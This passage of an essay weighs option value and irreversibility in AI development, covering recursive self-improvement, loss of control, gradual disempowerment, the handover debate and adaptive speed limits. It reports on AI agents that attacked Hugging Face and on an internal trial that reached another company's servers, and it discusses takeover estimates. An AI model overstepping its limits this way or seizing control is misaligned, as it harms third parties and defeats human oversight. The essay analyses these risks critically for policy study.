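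Full recursive self-improvement is harder to classify. A company can stop a training run and go back to an older model, but this might not undo a mistake if each model had built the next in ways nobody understood, because people could not tell which generation introduced a fault or which older model was safe to restore. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism*, Amodei says Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding. OpenAI has also grown more cautious. Its leaders once planned for an AI system that could do research by itself by March 2028, but The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that they now talk about a "tandem" of people and machines.

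Nobody has observed the full form, so the claim that it can't be undone is a prediction. But developers should learn a lot by waiting, because they can study the partial form already under way. For example, they can test whether people still find faults that a model has put into its successor. This is a reason for the waiting periods Amodei proposes, if companies use the time for such tests.

Complete loss of control would be irreversible almost by definition, since people who could still switch the systems off would not have lost control. Paul Christiano helped invent a key technique for training language models and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. In November, Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He thinks a swarm of AI models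 could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027.

Christiano's main evidence is that the agents that attacked Hugging Face acted almost as they would have in an attempted takeover. They did not see people as obstacles to overcome, and they lacked the ambition to take over completely. Those two differences matter most to whether a loss of control would be permanent. Hugging Face shut the agents out within days, so the attack is good evidence that a developer can lose control temporarily but much weaker evidence that people could lose it permanently. Christiano's coin-flip estimate is his own judgment, and nobody can calculate the odds from past cases.

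His recommendation depends less on the exact number. He wants developers to slow down now until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down sharply later. In the example, they would spend time turning a deployment worth 4 into one worth 19. Huang could accept the goal and reply that engineers can build these safeguards while development continues. They disagree about whether the safeguards will be ready in time. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, wants to use AI monitoring to keep people in control, but thezvi notes that even this plan requires a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set.

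### Losing control a little at a time

People could also lose control without any AI system seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, soldiers and taxpayers, and that the pressure to do so weakens as AI takes over people's work. They cite an earlier account by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, in which competition pushes companies to automate their operations and to prefer trading with other automated companies, because both are faster. Eventually the automated industries could keep an economy running without people.

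Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, described the same pressure in an October lecture at Harvard, published as *The Silent Consensus* with a note that the views are his own. He imagined a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts, allocate capital and manufacture better than people can. If people only slow the company down, its managers and owners have a strong incentive to step aside. If this happens at every company, the market may serve the demands of machines as much as those of people, even though nobody chose that result.

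*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that these scenarios all assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. That assumption may be wrong, because advanced AI needs chip factories, power stations and investors, which a society with failing institutions would struggle to maintain. Visible failures would also give people reasons to object. But the transfer of power might go well for years by every ordinary measure, including incomes and services, and then nobody would feel a need to interrupt it.

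A gradual transfer of work to AI may be hard to reverse. A hospital that lets AI schedule its operating rooms can go back to human schedulers after a week, but perhaps not after ten years without training any. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* calls human competence a stock that people use up without replacing. They add that the loss goes unnoticed because reviewers can still sound competent long after they have lost the ability to do the work.

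There is a little evidence that people are losing the ability to take back control, but it doesn't show that anyone has lost it. thezvi reports that Anthropic followed 2,000 Claude users and found that their sense of their own capabilities fell slightly over six months, particularly among young adults. Anthropic measured confidence rather than skill, however, and Claude's users are an unusual group. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a falling share of the code, but the company could hire more reviewers at any time.

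Delay is also a poor remedy, because there is no single irreversible step to postpone. The transfers may each be reversible when they happen but irreversible together. It is better to keep people practiced in decisions they may need to take back from AI, as airlines have pilots practice flying by hand. AI developers could also report how much of their own research they have automated, as the safety group Apollo Research has proposed, so that governments would notice a transfer before it went too far.

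### The debate over handover

Some people in AI safety would deliberately give AI systems control. In Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover*, Scott Alexander distinguishes handover, in which AI systems aligned with human interests hold positions of control, from successionism, the belief that AI should replace people whatever happens to them. He finds handover plausible and calls successionism very bad. He sees the state as a service provider and argues that if machines do the job better, people have no more reason to insist on human legislators than on human garbage collectors.

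Alexander's strongest argument concerns armies. A would-be dictator today needs human soldiers, many of whom would refuse to overthrow a democracy. If AI soldiers obeyed the president, the president could take power at any time, and if they needed orders from several officials, those officials could do so together. Alexander therefore suggests making AI soldiers loyal to democracy itself, though he admits that this would be "more final" than relying on human soldiers.

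His versions of handover differ in how easily people could reverse them. Voters could remove an AI president at the next election, and citizens could overrule an AI that voted on laws for them. The strongest version, in which people ask a godlike AI to arrange the world as it sees fit, would have neither safeguard. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) asks how anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent, and where most of humanity would have consented to its rule.

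Option value strengthens Teslo's objection. If people keep the power to take back control, they can still hand over more of it later, when they know more, but a permanent handover has to be right the first time. Alexander would reply that whoever holds the power to take back control could abuse it. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants people to remain in charge, but it is a clearer argument for safeguards against dictators than for giving AI unlimited power.

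It isn't clear how many people building AI want to hand governance over to it. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports a handover, but this is one writer's guess, not a survey result. Amodei rejects the idea, writing that "turning over governance to AI is a terrible idea" and comparing arguments for AI government to old arguments for autocracy. He has no objection in principle to letting AI drive a car or design a cancer drug from start to finish. Williams doubts him, partly because other leaders at Anthropic have sounded more favorable to a handover.

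thezvi thinks the denial matches Amodei's public record but that it doesn't solve the problem. The blogger argues that companies opposed to handover have no workable alternative for a world with superintelligence, and that the only plan that avoids handover without being at least as bad is not to build superintelligence. This is probably too confident about institutions nobody has tried yet. But Ball's account of competition shows how companies could drift into a handover that all their leaders had sincerely rejected.

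### Deaths during a delay are irreversible too

Accelerationists can reply that a patient who dies waiting for a cure cannot be brought back, so waiting is no more reversible than deploying. They are right that these deaths should count in full. In the example, preventing them is part of the benefit of 10 that the company permanently gives up by waiting in the first period. If that benefit were 20 per period, deploying now would be worth 23 and waiting 18, despite the irreversible harm.

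But a permanent loss gives waiting an option value only if it removes a choice that people could have used better later. If a year's delay leads to deaths that AI could have prevented, society can still deploy AI afterward, whereas extinction would kill everyone and remove every later choice. The deaths from delay therefore count when weighing a year's losses against the risk the year removes, but they don't cancel the extra value of being able to choose later. This distinction is no comfort to a patient with months to live, who has no later choice. A delay that still let doctors test promising treatments from existing models would address part of the objection.

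### Restrictions can outlast their reasons

Nuclear power is the accelerationists' favorite warning against too much caution. In his manifesto, Andreessen calls the failure to deploy it widely perhaps the most catastrophic mistake Western society has made in his lifetime. Per unit of electricity, nuclear power has killed far fewer people than coal, mostly because coal pollutes the air. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany decided to close its reactors sooner. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that this policy led to about 1,100 additional deaths a year, mainly because power stations burned more fossil fuel. Germany shut its last reactors in 2023, and reopening them would be very hard.

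People disagree about how much regulation contributed to the decline. American utilities were already canceling reactors in the mid-1970s, before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, because electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had expected. Construction costs were also rising, and safety rules caused only part of the increase. The latest large American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, started operating about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate. By then, American companies had built almost no reactors for a generation and had lost much of the skill to build them.

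The nuclear case shows that stopping an industry can also be partly irreversible, because workers leave and suppliers close. A limit on training frontier models would do less of this damage than a halt to reactor construction, because companies would still sell existing models and researchers would still study them. A long ban on all advanced AI research would be much closer to the nuclear case.

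Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) compares AI to early electricity to argue against Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants a moratorium on new data centers until the country has strong safeguards. An 1889 cartoon showed a lineman's body smoldering in overhead electric wires, and the magazine is thankful that nobody banned electricity. But New York did intervene. City crews cut down dangerous wires, and companies moved their lines underground. Electricity still spread, so the episode is a better argument against a general moratorium than against rules for a particular danger. The damage from a bad wire also stopped when someone cut the power.

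Governments can reduce the risk of outdated restrictions by giving them an expiry date, so that supporters have to justify them again. But a frightened legislature may still renew a bad rule every time. A limit that loosens automatically when models pass agreed tests would be less vulnerable to this, provided that officials can't keep changing the tests.

### When learning requires deployment

The argument for waiting is much weaker if people can learn about a system only by using it. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, noted that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. Altman rejects this assumption for AI when he argues for iterative deployment.

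Suppose that waiting teaches nothing, but that a trial on a tenth of the full scale reveals whether the system is safe. The trial yields 1 in the first period and, if the system is harmful, costs 15 in the second. Its value is

1 + (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 15) = 8.5,

which is much better than full deployment at 4 and nearly as good as waiting and learning at 9. If the company can end the trial before it does harm, its value rises to 10, so a small trial beats waiting even when waiting would teach just as much. Altman is right that use can be worth its risks, but the calculation favors a limited trial over a full launch.

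This works only if a small trial has small consequences. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which studies how companies should adopt AI, makes a similar case for pilot projects. It also cautions that deciding in stages counts as an option only if the possible losses are limited and the company can still choose differently later. OpenAI's July hacking test failed the first condition because an internal trial led to an attack on another company's servers. If a system might escape, the risk of a trial is closer to that of a full deployment than the trial's size suggests.

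Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model learning both by use and by waiting. In their model, a company can increase the scale of a technology but cannot reduce it, and a regulator sees no more than the company does. The company may suffer less than the public from a bad result or gain more from a good one. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit, a cap on scale that changes as evidence arrives, gives the public the best worst-case result. The cap stops the company from exceeding the limit but lets it go slower if it has private reasons for caution, which also helps the public.

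They also prove that this is the only such policy that the regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through. The result supports Amodei's preference for pacing over a pause, but it assumes that the regulator can enforce the cap and knows the best pace given the evidence it has. The model also has only one company and no foreign rivals, so it leaves out the difficulty that worries Huang most.

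An adaptive limit needs a firm cap. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) describes a company that stays just optimistic enough to continue when a regulator with the same beliefs would stop. In the paper's model, the results can be arbitrarily bad without a firm quota. This supports small official trials, called regulatory sandboxes, with a strict limit on how far a company can go before the results are in.

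### Would slowing down fix power in a few companies?

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, thinks the industry's biggest risk is the concentration of AI in a few companies. In remarks reported by Newcomer, he said that a world with many moderately capable models would be safer, because no single company or person could do outsized harm. He would profit from such a world, because his new company, River AI, sells businesses the means to own and improve their own models.

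The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the "Human Chauvinism" Trap of AI*, unlike Babuschkin's remarks, blames slower development for this concentration. It criticizes Ball for suggesting in his October lecture that knowledge about advanced AI might have to stay with a trusted few. The magazine thinks this would create a monopoly for a handful of companies or for the government. A rule limiting who may build powerful AI would create that danger, since the companies with permission would lobby to keep newcomers out.

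A limit on how capable anyone's models may become works against the concentration of power because it holds back the leaders first, though its enforcer would need considerable power of its own. Babuschkin's world of many moderately capable models is easier to reach if the frontier moves slowly. A race could also concentrate power more than any regulation if the first company to automate AI research pulled permanently ahead.

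Ball himself worries about this. In *These Parchment Barriers*, published in August, he argues that rulers have always depended on the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and that automation could end that dependence. Faster progress would make that happen sooner, whether or not the market was competitive. Stephen Casper, an incoming Harvard professor of public policy, fears concentrated power more than rogue AI and still supports a pause. In *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, an interview with Shapira, he even opposed research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. A perfectly obedient superintelligence would solve the problem of rogue AI but make its owner's power very hard to challenge.

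### How this differs from the precautionary principle

Critics often treat any argument for waiting as a form of the precautionary principle. The best-known version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, says that where damage could be serious or irreversible, governments should not postpone cost-effective measures against it because they lack full scientific certainty. Hardly anyone should object to that, because governments must still consider cost. A stronger version requires anyone who wants to do something new to prove first that it is safe. Andreessen opposes the principle because he thinks it would have prevented almost all progress since people first used fire.

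The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made the more damaging objection that the strong version of the precautionary principle contradicts itself. Every choice carries some risk, including doing nothing. Deploying AI might cause a catastrophe, and delaying it might let people die of diseases it could have cured, so the principle forbids both. People who think the principle gives a clear answer have usually considered only one of these dangers.

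An option-value argument avoids the contradiction because it counts the losses from waiting and can recommend deployment. Its weakness is that it needs an estimate of the probability of harm. *Robust Technology Regulation* notes that in a survey on the worst AI risks, even the middle half of forecasters' estimates differed by a factor of about 100. With a harm of 150, an estimate of 10 percent favors waiting, while an estimate of 0.1 percent favors deployment. In their paper with the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make reducing this uncertainty a major policy goal.

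If the harm is large enough, the disagreement about probability matters less. With a harm of 15,000, even the person who believes the risk is 0.1 percent should wait a period to find out whether the system is safe. But if that person would learn nothing by waiting, deploying now is still worth about 5, compared with 0 for never deploying. A strict precautionary principle would forbid deployment in both cases. Anyone who asks for a delay on grounds of option value should therefore explain to the other side what people will learn during it, how long that should take, and which results would allow deployment.
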